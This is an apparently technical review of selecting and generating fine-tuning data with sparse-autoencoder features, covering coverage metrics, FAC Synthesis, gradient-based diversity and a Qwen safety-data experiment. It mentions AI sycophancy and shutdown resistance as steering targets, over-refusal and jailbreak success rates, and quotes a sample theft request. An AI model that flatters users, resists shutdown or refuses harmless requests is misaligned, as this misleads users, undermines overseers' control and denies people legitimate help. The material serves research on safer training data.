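| D | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy coverage picks whichever example adds the most new features. It picks A first, which has four. It picks C next, because C adds cheating and stalking while B and D add nothing new. The developer trains on A and C, which together cover all six features.

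Maximum activation, as in IGDS, ranks the examples by the general feature. B scores 9 and D scores 8, so the developer trains on those two. They cover only three features. The two rules select no examples in common.

SAE-GreedSelect can produce a third result, because it accepts the first example that adds anything new rather than the one that adds the most. If B has the longest instruction and A the next longest, it selects B, then accepts A because A adds the drugs feature. The subset is now full, so the method stops before reaching C.

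B and D would be the better pair if post-training links refusal to one general concept of harm, and A and C would be better if it links refusal to each kind of request separately.

### Why choosing a set differs from scoring examples

Maximum activation gives each example a fixed score, so it will select two near-copies if both score highly. How much an example adds to coverage depends on what is already in the subset. In the worked example, B has three features, but none of them is new once the developer has chosen A.

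This is an example of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A function f that assigns a value to each set of examples is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T and any example v outside T,

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

An example never adds more to the larger set than it does to the smaller one. Counting covered features satisfies this condition but ignores how strongly features fire. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use a smoother function for images:

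F(S) = Σ_c ln(1 + Σ_{i in S} x_i(c))

Here x_i(c) is the pooled activation of feature c on example i. Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of a feature's activation adds less than the one before.

In the table above, F is 5.89 for A alone, 6.04 for B, 4.09 for C and 4.28 for D, so B comes first. D is worth more than C on its own, but after B it adds only 1.28 because the subset already has plenty of theft. C adds 3.18 and A adds 2.66, so C comes second.

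Finding the best set would require comparing an enormous number of combinations. If the function F is submodular and never falls when an example is added, choosing the example that increases F most at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. This guarantee doesn't extend to the accuracy of a model trained on the selected examples.

Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Matched Data, Better Models*, apply this idea to image–caption pairs from the web, which contain many duplicates and poor captions. Most filters score each pair separately and keep those above a threshold. Submodular Distribution Matching (SDM) chooses a set:

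1. Train an SAE to describe the pairs by their features.
2. Estimate how features are distributed in a target dataset.
3. Select a subset whose feature distribution is close to the target's, using submodular maximisation.

Matching a distribution is more demanding than coverage because it also requires getting each feature's frequency right. A simple way to combine it with diminishing returns is to give credit for a feature only up to a quota. If the target calls for 50 examples about theft and 5 about stalking, the fifty-first theft example gets no credit for theft, while the fifth stalking example still counts. The mathematical argument by Li and colleagues also supports matching frequencies better than it supports the other goals. The drawback is that behaviours that are rare in the target will stay rare in the subset, even if they are dangerous.

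Das and colleagues tested SDM on DataComp-medium, a standard benchmark for filtering image–caption data. Among methods that use only the benchmark's own data and no outside models, SDM had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a test of image recognition, and the highest average across 38 tasks. On the full benchmark, it came within 1% of the best result while using less than a fifth of the leading method's computing time.

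### Tests against random selection and dense embeddings

Zhang and colleagues ran SDM on four other image datasets while evaluating a method of their own. They selected subsets of five sizes, from 10% to 70% of each dataset, trained an image classifier on each subset and averaged the results over three runs. SDM beat random selection in only 12 of 20 comparisons. With 10% of the data, it did much better than random selection (61.0 versus 52.3) on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds are shown on water backgrounds and most land birds on land backgrounds. On Stanford Cars, it did worse than random selection at four of the five sizes.

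These datasets are much smaller than DataComp and have reliable labels, so there may be less for a filter to remove. The comparison therefore suggests that SDM's advantage may not extend to cleaner data, but it does not contradict the original result. Zhang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method did better.

That method maximises F plus a term that gives an image more credit if its features recur in similar images. It beat random selection in all 20 comparisons. The term's effect on NABirds, a set of bird photographs, is a reason to be careful about pursuing rare features for their own sake. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on 10% of the images.

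| Selection rule | Accuracy on NABirds (%) |
|---|---|
| Images with the rarest features | 33.1 |
| Random | 35.6 |
| F without the extra term | 37.9 |
| F with the extra term | 42.9 |

Choosing images with the rarest features worked worse than choosing at random, because it tends to pick odd images that resemble nothing else in the dataset. Favoring rare features more moderately helped. Only 160 of the 23,929 training images activate a feature for human hands. A random 10% subset contained 20 of them, and the subset chosen with F contained 60. Accuracy on test images with prominent hands rose from 28.6% with the random subset to 51.4% with the F subset. This fits the idea that adding examples of a rare feature improves results where the feature occurs, although the two subsets differed in many other ways.

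Zhang and colleagues also replaced the SAE features with dense embeddings while keeping the selection rule the same. Without the extra term, this change lowered accuracy on NABirds from 37.9% to 31.8% at the 10% budget. The two versions were less than one point apart at 30% and 50%, and they tied on Waterbirds at 10%. Using SAE features can therefore yield better training data than using dense embeddings under the same rule, but in this test most of the benefit came when the budget was small.

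Another of their controls shows that a simple property of the data can explain much of the gain. On Waterbirds, their method raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 52.3% with random selection to 68.6%. It had selected more birds against unusual backgrounds. When they chose images at random but matched the method's number from each combination of bird and background, accuracy was 63.7%. The mix of groups alone accounted for 11.4 of the 16.3 points. For instruction data, a length-matched control could similarly show how much of a gain comes from length.

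| Control | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matched on a simple property | No, though they tried the longest texts | No | Yes, on bird and background |
| Same rule with dense embeddings | No, though they tried a different embedding filter | No | Yes |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported | Three |

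The two language-model studies have the weaker controls. The only test of SDM by a second group used different data, and none of these studies repeats the experiments of Yang and colleagues or Shi and colleagues. For post-training, there still seems to be little evidence that selecting by features yields better data than selecting by length or embeddings.

The language-model experiments also measured instruction following, maths, summarisation and translation. They did not test whether a model refuses a kind of harmful request that it had not seen in training, and selection may be unable to help with that. If no example in the pool activates the feature for cheating in exams, no selection rule can cover that feature, and someone has to write a new example.

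## Experiments that generate examples for missing features

Li and colleagues automated the writing of examples that a pool lacks. They named their method FAC Synthesis, after their coverage measure. A language model writes texts for each missing feature, and they use the SAE to check whether the texts activate that feature. They compared models trained on these texts with models trained on data from seven other generation methods.

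### From a missing feature to a training example

For each missing feature, FAC Synthesis works as follows:

1. Give a language model the feature's description and some text spans that activate it, and ask for several candidate examples.
2. Run the SAE on the candidates. Pick the one that activates the feature most strongly and the one that activates it most weakly.
3. Put this pair in a second prompt and ask for more examples.
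4. Discard every new example that does not activate the feature, and keep those with the strongest activations.

Feature 2039, which responds to questions about robbery, was one of the 214 missing features for toxicity detection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote candidates from the feature's description and spans. For example, one candidate might be a question about choosing a bicycle lock, which activates the feature at 0.3, and another a request for help breaking into a house, which activates it at 6.5. The second prompt would include both, the burglary request as an example of what to write and the bicycle lock question as one that falls short. In one text that Li and colleagues report from this process, the speaker asks "what should i steal from a rich neighbor's house" without getting caught. They add this text to the training set with the label "toxic".

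The prompt for this task requests short, casual queries with slang and mild grammar mistakes, and labels them all toxic. A detector could therefore partly learn to treat casual writing as toxic. The test set, ToxicChat, limits this problem because its 2,853 queries come from real users and only 7.33% are toxic. Many of the harmless queries are presumably casual too, so a detector that relied on style would raise many false alarms.

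The contrasting pair makes the generator more reliable. At an activation threshold of zero, the texts Li and colleagues generated with only the first prompt activated 149 of the 214 missing toxicity features (69.6%), and those generated with the pair activated 175 (81.8%). At a threshold of 1, the shares fall to 41.1% and 45.8%, so even the full method left more than half of the missing features without a clear example.

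### Results on four tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- **Toxicity detection.** The model flags harmful queries in ToxicChat. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of flagged queries that are toxic as the detector catches more and more of the toxic ones. Random guessing would score about 7 out of 100.
- **Reward modelling.** The model predicts which of two responses people prefer, on the 2,985 pairs of a benchmark called RewardBench.
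- **Behaviour steering.** Researchers average the difference in activations between two opposite answers, then add that direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, to change its behaviour. The control rate is the accuracy when they add the direction minus the accuracy when they subtract it. The behaviours are sycophancy and "survival instinct", meaning resistance to being shut down.
- **Instruction following.** GPT-4-Turbo compares the model's responses to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval 2 with its own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

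The competing methods range from simple prompting to methods with an explicit target. SynAlign is designed to match the distribution of existing data. Magpie gives a chat model an almost empty prompt, so the model generates its own user requests. Another method, proposed in *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), looks for gaps in a model's gradients instead of its features.

Every method had the same budget of synthetic examples: 200 for toxicity, 300 for reward modelling, 3 for steering and 2,000 for instruction following.

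| Task | No synthetic data | Full human-labelled dataset | Best rival | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | 38.97 | 49.59 | 58.83 (SynAlign) | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy, %) | 62.90 | 71.21 | 72.75 (Magpie) | 76.22 |
| Sycophancy (control rate) | 16.67 | 28.00 | 21.33 (SynAlign) | 40.67 |
| Survival instinct (control rate) | −2.00 | 14.00 | 23.33 (SAO) | 40.00 |
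| Instruction following (win rate, %) | 1.80 | 5.18 | 11.06 (SynAlign) | 21.26 |

FAC Synthesis scored highest on every task. None of the test sets depends on the SAE, so an SAE error that spoiled the training data could not also raise the test scores. The method also beat training on the full human-labelled data, so the real toxic requests in its anchor set do not fully explain its advantage.

The 3.77-point lead in toxicity detection is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two methods' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 4.41 and 3.80. Those results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the rest of it fixed. Li and colleagues also ran a "head-only" version, which trains just the final layer that turns the model's activations into an output. This lowers every method's score but makes the results much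 more stable.

| Training data | LoRA | Head-only |
|---|---|---|
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6 ± 2.3 | 44.3 ± 1.1 |
| SynAlign | 58.8 ± 3.8 | 42.7 ± 0.5 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.1 ± 6.4 | 45.4 ± 0.9 |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.6 ± 4.4 | 49.1 ± 0.5 |

SynAlign drops from second place to below the full dataset, while FAC Synthesis still leads its nearest rival by almost four points. The smaller score is therefore better evidence than the larger one that FAC Synthesis works.

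FAC Synthesis's reward-modelling results varied by category, which the average doesn't show. With LoRA, it had the highest accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety. On reasoning it scored 62.6%, compared with 75.8% for SynAlign and 67.7% for the model without synthetic data. The new examples may have made the reward model worse at judging reasoning. With head-only training, FAC Synthesis beat the starting model on reasoning but trailed SynAlign by four points.

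### The comparison with 300,000 examples

Li and colleagues emphasise that their 2,000 examples give about the same AlpacaEval 2 win rate as 300,000 from Magpie. However, they took Magpie's figures from the paper that introduced it and did not train a new model on the larger dataset. Both results come from fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, but Li and colleagues used LoRA in their own set-up. Any difference in training would also affect the win rate, so the 150-fold difference in dataset size does not measure the effect of coverage alone. Their comparison using equal numbers of examples, in which 2,000 from Magpie gave a win rate of 6.65%, is more reliable.

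Formatting might explain part of FAC Synthesis's result in that comparison. The prompt used to generate its responses requires Markdown headings and bullet points, and asks for detailed answers of fewer than 600 words. LMArena's users reward this style, and GPT-4-Turbo may do so too. FAC Synthesis scored 20.27% on AlpacaEval's corrected win rate, which adjusts for length but not for formatting, so length does not explain the result.

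The choice of features also took the benchmark into account. GPT-4o-mini graded each feature's relevance to instruction following using a guideline that names AlpacaEval 2.0 and describes the kind of answer that scores well on it. This gives FAC Synthesis information about the test that the rival methods may not have had, though it doesn't leak test questions.

### Separating coverage from other causes

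FAC Synthesis differs from the methods it was compared with in its prompts, its filter and its source of ideas, so a better score does not show that filling gaps caused the improvement. Li and colleagues ran two controls on toxicity detection with the same number of examples. In the first, they clustered the model's raw activations and generated texts for the clusters with few examples. In the second, they generated texts for randomly chosen SAE features.

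| Target of the new examples | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None | 38.97 |
| Sparse clusters of raw activations | 45.57 |
| Random SAE features | 50.61 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.60 |

Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features make better targets than clusters, and that choosing the missing features adds a further 12 points. They had assumed in their mathematical comparison that features were preferable, and the first conclusion gives that assumption some empirical support.

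The second is harder to accept, because the missing features are relevant to toxicity as well as absent from the starting data. Features chosen at random from the whole dictionary will mostly be irrelevant to toxicity, like the one for "According". The 12 points could therefore come from writing about harmful subjects, whether or not the data already covered them. A better control, which Li and colleagues do not report, would generate 200 examples for relevant features that the starting data already activates, such as more requests about weapons if it already has plenty.

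It is also unclear whether the controls and FAC Synthesis were trained the same way. Li and colleagues state that their toxicity comparisons use head-only training unless they specify otherwise, and they note no exception here, but the 62.60 comes from LoRA. If the controls were head-only, the right figure for FAC Synthesis would be 49.12, and random features would have scored higher. Several related tests of small changes to the method also produced scores near 62.60, so this whole group probably used LoRA, but Li and colleagues do not confirm it.

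Another experiment changed how many of the missing features the new examples targeted. The toxicity and reward-modelling scores below come from head-only training.

| Missing features targeted | Toxicity (AUPRC) | Reward modelling (%) | Sycophancy | Survival instinct | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.6 | 68.6 | 6.0 | 21.3 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 46.6 | 71.6 | 18.7 | 28.7 | 18.1 |
| 100% | 49.1 | 74.8 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 21.3 |

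Scores rose with coverage on every task. For toxicity, though, the first 30% of features produced about two-thirds of the total gain over the starting model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply having some varied toxic examples. Every coverage level used the same formatting instructions, so formatting cannot explain why the win rate doubled between the first row and the last.

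Targeting more features normally means adding more examples, which could itself improve the model. To rule this out for toxicity, Li and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed total of 200 examples. Targeting 30% of the missing features gave about three examples to each of 64 features, and targeting all of them gave about one to each of 214. Performance still rose with the number of features, so the 200 examples helped more when spread over many harmful subjects than when concentrated on a few. This is the best evidence in the paper that breadth matters, because the amount of data stayed the same and every target was both relevant and missing. It does not show that the subjects have to be ones the data lacks.

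Generating more examples for each missing feature also helped, but less. When Li and colleagues increased the number from one to five, AUPRC rose with each added example, though by smaller amounts. The mathematical argument also supports using more than one example per feature. A developer with a small budget could start with one good example for each missing feature and add more where tests still show mistakes.

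### What the correlation of 0.95 rests on

Li and colleagues also measured how the coverage of different synthetic datasets correlated with the performance of models trained on them. The correlation was 0.95 for toxicity detection, 0.85 for reward modelling, 0.88 and 0.79 for the two steering behaviours, and 0.72 for instruction following.

The paper's text does not give the number of datasets behind the 0.95 correlation for coverage. The main comparison has eight synthetic datasets, one for each method. If the correlation uses those eight, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99, which still points to a strong relationship. The correlation of −0.58 for the share of distinct words would have an interval from about −0.91 to 0.21, which includes zero, so the evidence that lexical variety harms a detector would be weak.

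The main difficulty, which more datasets would not remove, is that coverage could predict performance without causing it. A method that generates realistic, clearly harmful requests will tend to activate more toxicity features and also produce a better detector. FAC Synthesis adds to the problem because its filter selects directly for coverage, so its dataset will usually have high coverage. If its examples are better for some other reason, that one dataset can strengthen the correlation considerably. The experiment with 200 examples avoids most of this problem because one method generated all the data and only the number of targets changed.

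For steering, the correlation means even less. There are just five missing features for sycophancy, so the share covered can take only six values.

### Errors in labels and changes to the SAE

Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted some feature labels to see how much wrong labels matter. The overlap in the table is the number of features in both the original and new lists of gaps, divided by the number in at least one of the lists.

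| Change | Overlap with the original list | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.60 |
| Flip 10% of relevance labels | 82% | 61.55 |
| Flip 20% of relevance labels | 67% | 59.69 |
| Shorten 20% of descriptions | 100% | 61.75 |
| Swap 20% of descriptions for those of other features | 100% | 58.85 |

The worst case lost less than four points, which is within the variation between runs. Lists of gaps that differed by a third produced detectors of similar quality, so a developer does not need a perfect list to benefit from this method. The similar results are also a reason not to give much weight to any single gap.

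Changing the SAE's dictionary size or sparsity also had little effect. Dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 131,072 features gave scores of 59.74, 62.60 and 62.67. Allowing 10, 20 or 40 active features per token gave 61.62, 62.60 and 62.89. Li and colleagues do not report how much the lists of missing features overlapped in these tests. The lists probably differed, since dictionary size changes how an SAE divides concepts, but they were about equally useful as prompts for new data. The choice of layer mattered more, with features from layer 16 of Llama giving a score 3.46 points higher than features from layer 24.

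These tests, along with the small effect of weighting FAC by frequency or strength, suggest that the SAE is a good source of many distinct, relevant subjects. They give less support to the idea that it precisely measures what a model has yet to learn.

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 improved the detector but left the number of missing features almost unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to stricter filtering, which removes texts that activate the feature only weakly. At 4, few features still counted as missing, so there were too few targets and performance fell.

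FAC Synthesis can also run more than once. After training a detector with an AUPRC of 61.08, Li and colleagues searched it for missing features and found 113. A second round of examples activated 64% of these features and raised the AUPRC to 64.18. They did not compare this round with adding an equal number of new examples on subjects the model already covered, so it may have helped only because it added data.

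### Transfer between models

Li and colleagues tested whether one model's gaps are useful for another. They generated a single toxicity dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using that model's own features, and then used it to train detectors from three models, updating only each detector's head.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 |
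| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 |

All three models improved, and Llama gained the least. A larger experiment tested all 27 combinations of the three models as the source of features, the writer of the examples and the base of the detector. Detectors based on Qwen2 scored 1.60 to 5.13 points higher with Llama's features than with Qwen2's own, whichever model wrote the examples. Detectors based on Llama did best with Mistral's features.

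These results are useful in practice because a developer can train one SAE and use the resulting data for several models. Training the SAE took about four and a half hours on four H100 processors. The results do not establish the larger claim that the three model families share a feature space. The data transferred between models is ordinary text, and a varied collection of harmful requests should help any detector, even if the models represent harm quite differently.

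Qwen2 and Llama both did better with another model's features than with their own. This also weakens the case for measuring coverage inside the target model, because it suggests that a model's own features aren't always the best guide to what it needs. How well a feature list works as a set of writing prompts may matter more than whether it describes the model that will learn from the data.

At five settings for output randomness, texts written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced Llama detectors that scored 1.9 to 4.2 points higher than those produced with texts by GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the writer matches the detector. But Llama was also the most reliable writer for the other two models, so it may just be better at turning these descriptions into realistic harmful queries.

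### Steering and reasoning

The steering results in the main table rest on only five missing features for sycophancy, seven for survival instinct and three synthetic examples, so the wording of any one example can change the result. The starting model's control rate for sycophancy was 16.67 with a standard deviation of 38.44, which makes the baseline very noisy. Targeting 30% of the five sycophancy features means targeting only one or two, so the increase from 6.0 to 40.7 is hard to interpret.

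Some of the features are also questionable. Feature 43123, which GPT-4o-mini judged relevant to survival instinct, activates on complaints such as "How incompetent are you?" The example generated for it contrasts an apology with a defensive reply and doesn't mention shutting the model down. A model trained on it might become more polite under criticism, which is a different behaviour from accepting a shutdown.

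Reasoning is the clearest limit, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They fine-tuned three models on data from FAC Synthesis and tested them on maths problems from GSM8K and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | LiveCodeBench before (%) | LiveCodeBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.8 | 84.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
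| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 85.3 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

The gains amount to 10, 20 and 4 more correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 131 problems, which would mean the models solved zero, two and one more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and there is no control model trained on other data.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on computations spread over several layers, while their SAE reads only one. Another reason may be that a feature description such as "step-by-step working" does not specify which steps a model gets wrong. In contrast, when a generator writes a text about robbery from a robbery feature, that text is a useful training example for a detector. Ma and colleagues also found that supposed reasoning features often respond to words like "wait", so new text could activate such a feature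 without containing any better reasoning.

### Finding gaps with gradients

Jung and colleagues developed their method for reasoning. They describe each training example by its gradient, the change in a model's weights that would make the example's answer more probable. A problem about trains and one about apples may have similar gradients because they require the same calculation, while two problems about apples may have different gradients because they require different calculations.

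The idea comes from a standard approximation. Training on an example z with a small step reduces the loss on a test example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient of the loss on each example. The product is large when the gradients point the same way. If nobody knows which test examples matter, a training set whose gradients point in many directions has a better chance of helping with whichever ones turn up.

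Gradients are enormous, since they have one number for each weight. Jung and colleagues compute them with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scale each one to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers. They then measure the diversity of a dataset with a score called G-Vendi:

G-Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of products between all pairs of gradients, divided by the number of examples. They add up to 1 and show how much of the dataset points in each independent direction. The score can be read as an effective number of different examples. Four examples with the same gradient score 1, and four with unrelated gradients score 4. If three share a direction and the fourth is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75. Replacing one of the three with one in a new, unrelated direction raises the score to about 2.83. Unlike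 feature coverage, the score depends on how often each kind of example occurs.

To test the score, Jung and colleagues generated about 3 million examples for two tasks, maths and natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets of varying diversity and trained a model on each. A single pipeline generated all the data for each task, so quality varied little. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90 for maths and 0.89 for inference. The same formula applied to dense embeddings gave 0.75 and 0.84. Some subsets of 10,000 diverse examples led to better results than less diverse subsets of 100,000. These subsets are a firmer basis for a correlation than the datasets in the study of FAC, because there are far more of them and those for each task come from the same source.

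Another experiment separated variety of method from variety of topic. One maths dataset was generated from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, the fictional people whose interests set the scene, and the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. A model trained on 10,000 examples from the first dataset scored 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the same number from the second. G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly, while the score based on embeddings ranked the second higher.

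Prismatic Synthesis uses gradients to choose new data:

1. Cluster the existing examples by their gradients.
2. Show a language model five existing examples and ask it for new ones.
3. Keep only the new examples that fall into clusters with few members, then repeat.

For maths, Jung and colleagues also sampled three solutions to each new problem and required at least two to reach the same answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting set of roughly one million problems averaged 75.3% on seven difficult benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size but learned from a teacher about twenty times larger than the one Jung and colleagues used, averaged 72.8%. In a separate comparison, ordinary generation and generation with personas both stopped improving results between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while Prismatic Synthesis continued to help beyond that point.

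The G-Vendi results are evidence against Li and colleagues' claim that gradient methods are hard to transfer because the gradients come from one particular model. G-Vendi scores from a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the datasets much as the original scores did, with a correlation of 0.90, and more diverse datasets helped student models of several sizes and families.

Li and colleagues found that Prismatic Synthesis did much worse than FAC Synthesis on instruction following, with a win rate of 8.94% against 21.26%. The test suited FAC Synthesis, which uses its anchor set and relevance labels to target the task. Jung and colleagues designed Prismatic Synthesis for cases without a known target, and a budget of a few hundred or a few thousand examples allows few repetitions of the loop. Neither group compared the two methods on generating data for maths or code, where FAC Synthesis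 barely helped.

The methods also find different gaps. Every gradient cluster contains at least one example, so Prismatic Synthesis adds to rare kinds of example and reaches a new kind only when the generator happens to produce one. Developers can use an SAE to find subjects with no examples at all, as long as its dictionary contains a matching feature. They can also read a feature's description and reject it or give it to a generator, while someone has to inspect the examples in a sparse cluster before it has a description.

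Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi cannot rank datasets from unrelated sources, because differences in quality would outweigh differences in diversity. They propose a future version that also measures relevance to a chosen target. To use it on a safety dataset, a developer would need examples of the behaviour they want, much as FAC Synthesis requires an anchor set.

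## Experiments on rare safety failures and endless repetition

The toxicity detectors that Li and colleagues trained only had to flag harmful queries. A chat assistant has to respond to queries, so it can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. *Qwen-Scope* tests whether training examples for missing features reduce these failures. It also describes an experiment in which the Qwen Team used features to make a model repeat the same text endlessly, so that training could teach it not to.

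### Writing examples for missing safety features

For the safety experiment, the Qwen Team used Qwen3-8B and an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 30 of the model's 36. The safety data came from WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. This corpus contains direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests, and adversarial versions of both, worded like attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

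The method has five steps:

1. A judge model scores how useful each feature would be for safety training, and the features above a cut-off form the target list.
2. The SAE processes a seed set, a sample of WildJailbreak with all four kinds of prompt. Targets that never fire on it get priority.
3. GPT-4 writes a direct request from the feature's description, then rewrites it in several adversarial styles that keep the same intent.
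4. Each prompt gets a label, harmful or harmless. GPT-3.5 writes most of the responses: refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones.
5. The SAE processes the new prompt, and the Qwen Team keep the example only if the target feature fires on at least one token.

For the feature about cheating in exams, one prompt might ask how to hide notes from an invigilator, and the paired response would refuse. Another might come from a teacher who wants to prevent cheating, and the response would help. The SAE check applies only to the prompt, so it would not catch a bad response.

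The target list can include only concepts that the SAE learned. Alibaba Cloud says the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes a figure of 36 trillion for Qwen3's pretraining. That is about one token of SAE training data for every 72,000 tokens of pretraining data. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about five times in the SAE's data, which may be too few for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

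### What 99.74% coverage measures

The feature-driven examples covered 99.74% of the target features. With the same budget, synthetic safety examples written without target features and examples sampled from WildJailbreak each left a substantial share uncovered.

The Qwen Team call this the method's "central empirical advantage", but the filter guarantees part of it. Step 5 keeps only examples that fire their target feature, so one surviving example is enough for a target to count as covered. If only one attempt in five fired the intended feature, ten attempts per feature would cover about 89% of the targets, and thirty would cover 99.9%. High coverage can therefore come from repeated attempts, and the Qwen Team do not report how many candidates they discarded.

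The result shows that the descriptions were good enough for GPT-4 to eventually write examples that activated nearly every target feature. FAC Synthesis activated only 81.8% of its missing toxicity features at the same threshold of zero. But the same SAE was used to choose the targets and check the examples, so a feature that responds to a surface cue would pass both steps.

### Fewer needless refusals, but no fewer successful attacks

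To see whether the examples improve behaviour, the Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 50,000 general examples from Alpaca plus various safety mixtures. They tested the models on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set. In the table, attack success is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and needless refusals are the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

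| Safety data added to Alpaca | Attack success | Needless refusals | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

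The main comparison is between the last two rows, where the amount of data is the same. Feature-driven examples raised safety accuracy by 5.75 points. The Qwen Team do not define this accuracy, but in all seven rows it equals

accuracy = 100 − (attack success + needless refusals)/2

Accuracy is 100 − (20.0 + 36.0)/2 = 72.00 with the random examples and 100 − (24.0 + 20.5)/2 = 77.75 with the feature-driven examples. Needless refusals were 15.5 points lower with the feature-driven examples, which added 7.75 points to accuracy. Attack success was 4 points higher, which subtracted 2 points. The whole gain therefore comes from refusing fewer harmless requests.

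The formula weights both errors equally, but a developer might not. If one successful attack is more than about four times as bad as one needless refusal, the model trained on random examples is better.

Every error rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. If so, attacks succeeded on 8 more prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Needless refusals fell by 31, which is probably too many to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. But results also vary between training runs, and the Qwen Team report no repeated runs.

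A model could refuse fewer harmless requests simply by refusing less of everything. To separate this from a real improvement, signal detection theory offers a measure called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful prompts refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often has a d′ of 0, and a model that tells them apart better has a higher d′. From the table, d′ is about 1.20 with no safety data, 1.17 with 8,000 real examples and 1.20 with random synthetic ones. By this measure, those two safety mixtures made the model more reluctant to answer but no better at recognising harm. The feature-driven mixture has a d′ of 1.53, close to the 1.60 for 120,000 real examples. This advantage does not show up in the attack rate alone, though with 200 prompts of each kind the increase from 1.20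 to 1.53 is less than two standard errors.

The result doesn't fit the original reason for the experiment very well. If the model knows certain harmful concepts but hasn't learned to refuse them, new examples should mainly reduce successful attacks that involve those concepts. Overall attack success did not fall. Attacks involving the missing concepts might still have succeeded less often, since those concepts could make up a small part of the test, but the Qwen Team do not report separate results for prompts that activate the missing features.

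Harmless examples may explain the improvement better. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that training on harmful prompts alone makes models refuse too much. The Qwen Team balanced harmful and harmless examples, but the harmless prompts in the feature-driven set may have been closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful, like the teacher's question about cheating. Such examples would teach a model that a sensitive subject is not enough reason to refuse.

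The random synthetic examples are a fairer control than the random features that Li and colleagues used, because the synthetic examples all concern safety. But neither control shows whether the features had to be missing from the training data. The Qwen Team also used Gemini-3-Flash to write both prompts and responses and describes the results as very close, but gives no figures.

### Comparison with larger safety datasets

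The feature-driven mixture, with 8,000 safety examples in total, scored only one point below the mixture with 120,000 real ones. Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency, which matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000.

That ratio is uncertain because accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of real data. It fell from 71.75 to 70.25 between 8,000 and 40,000 examples, then rose to 78.75 at 120,000. A mixture of real examples would presumably reach 77.75 between 40,000 and 120,000, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 15. The ratio also includes only the examples used for training, not the work of labelling features and generating and discarding candidates.

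The first 8,000 real examples cut attack success from 73.0% to 22.0%, but increasing the number to 200,000 left it at 24.0%. *WildTeaming at Scale* also reports a significant improvement from just 2,000 examples. Beyond the first few thousand, more data mostly changed how often the model refused harmless requests, and the feature-driven examples had much the same effect.

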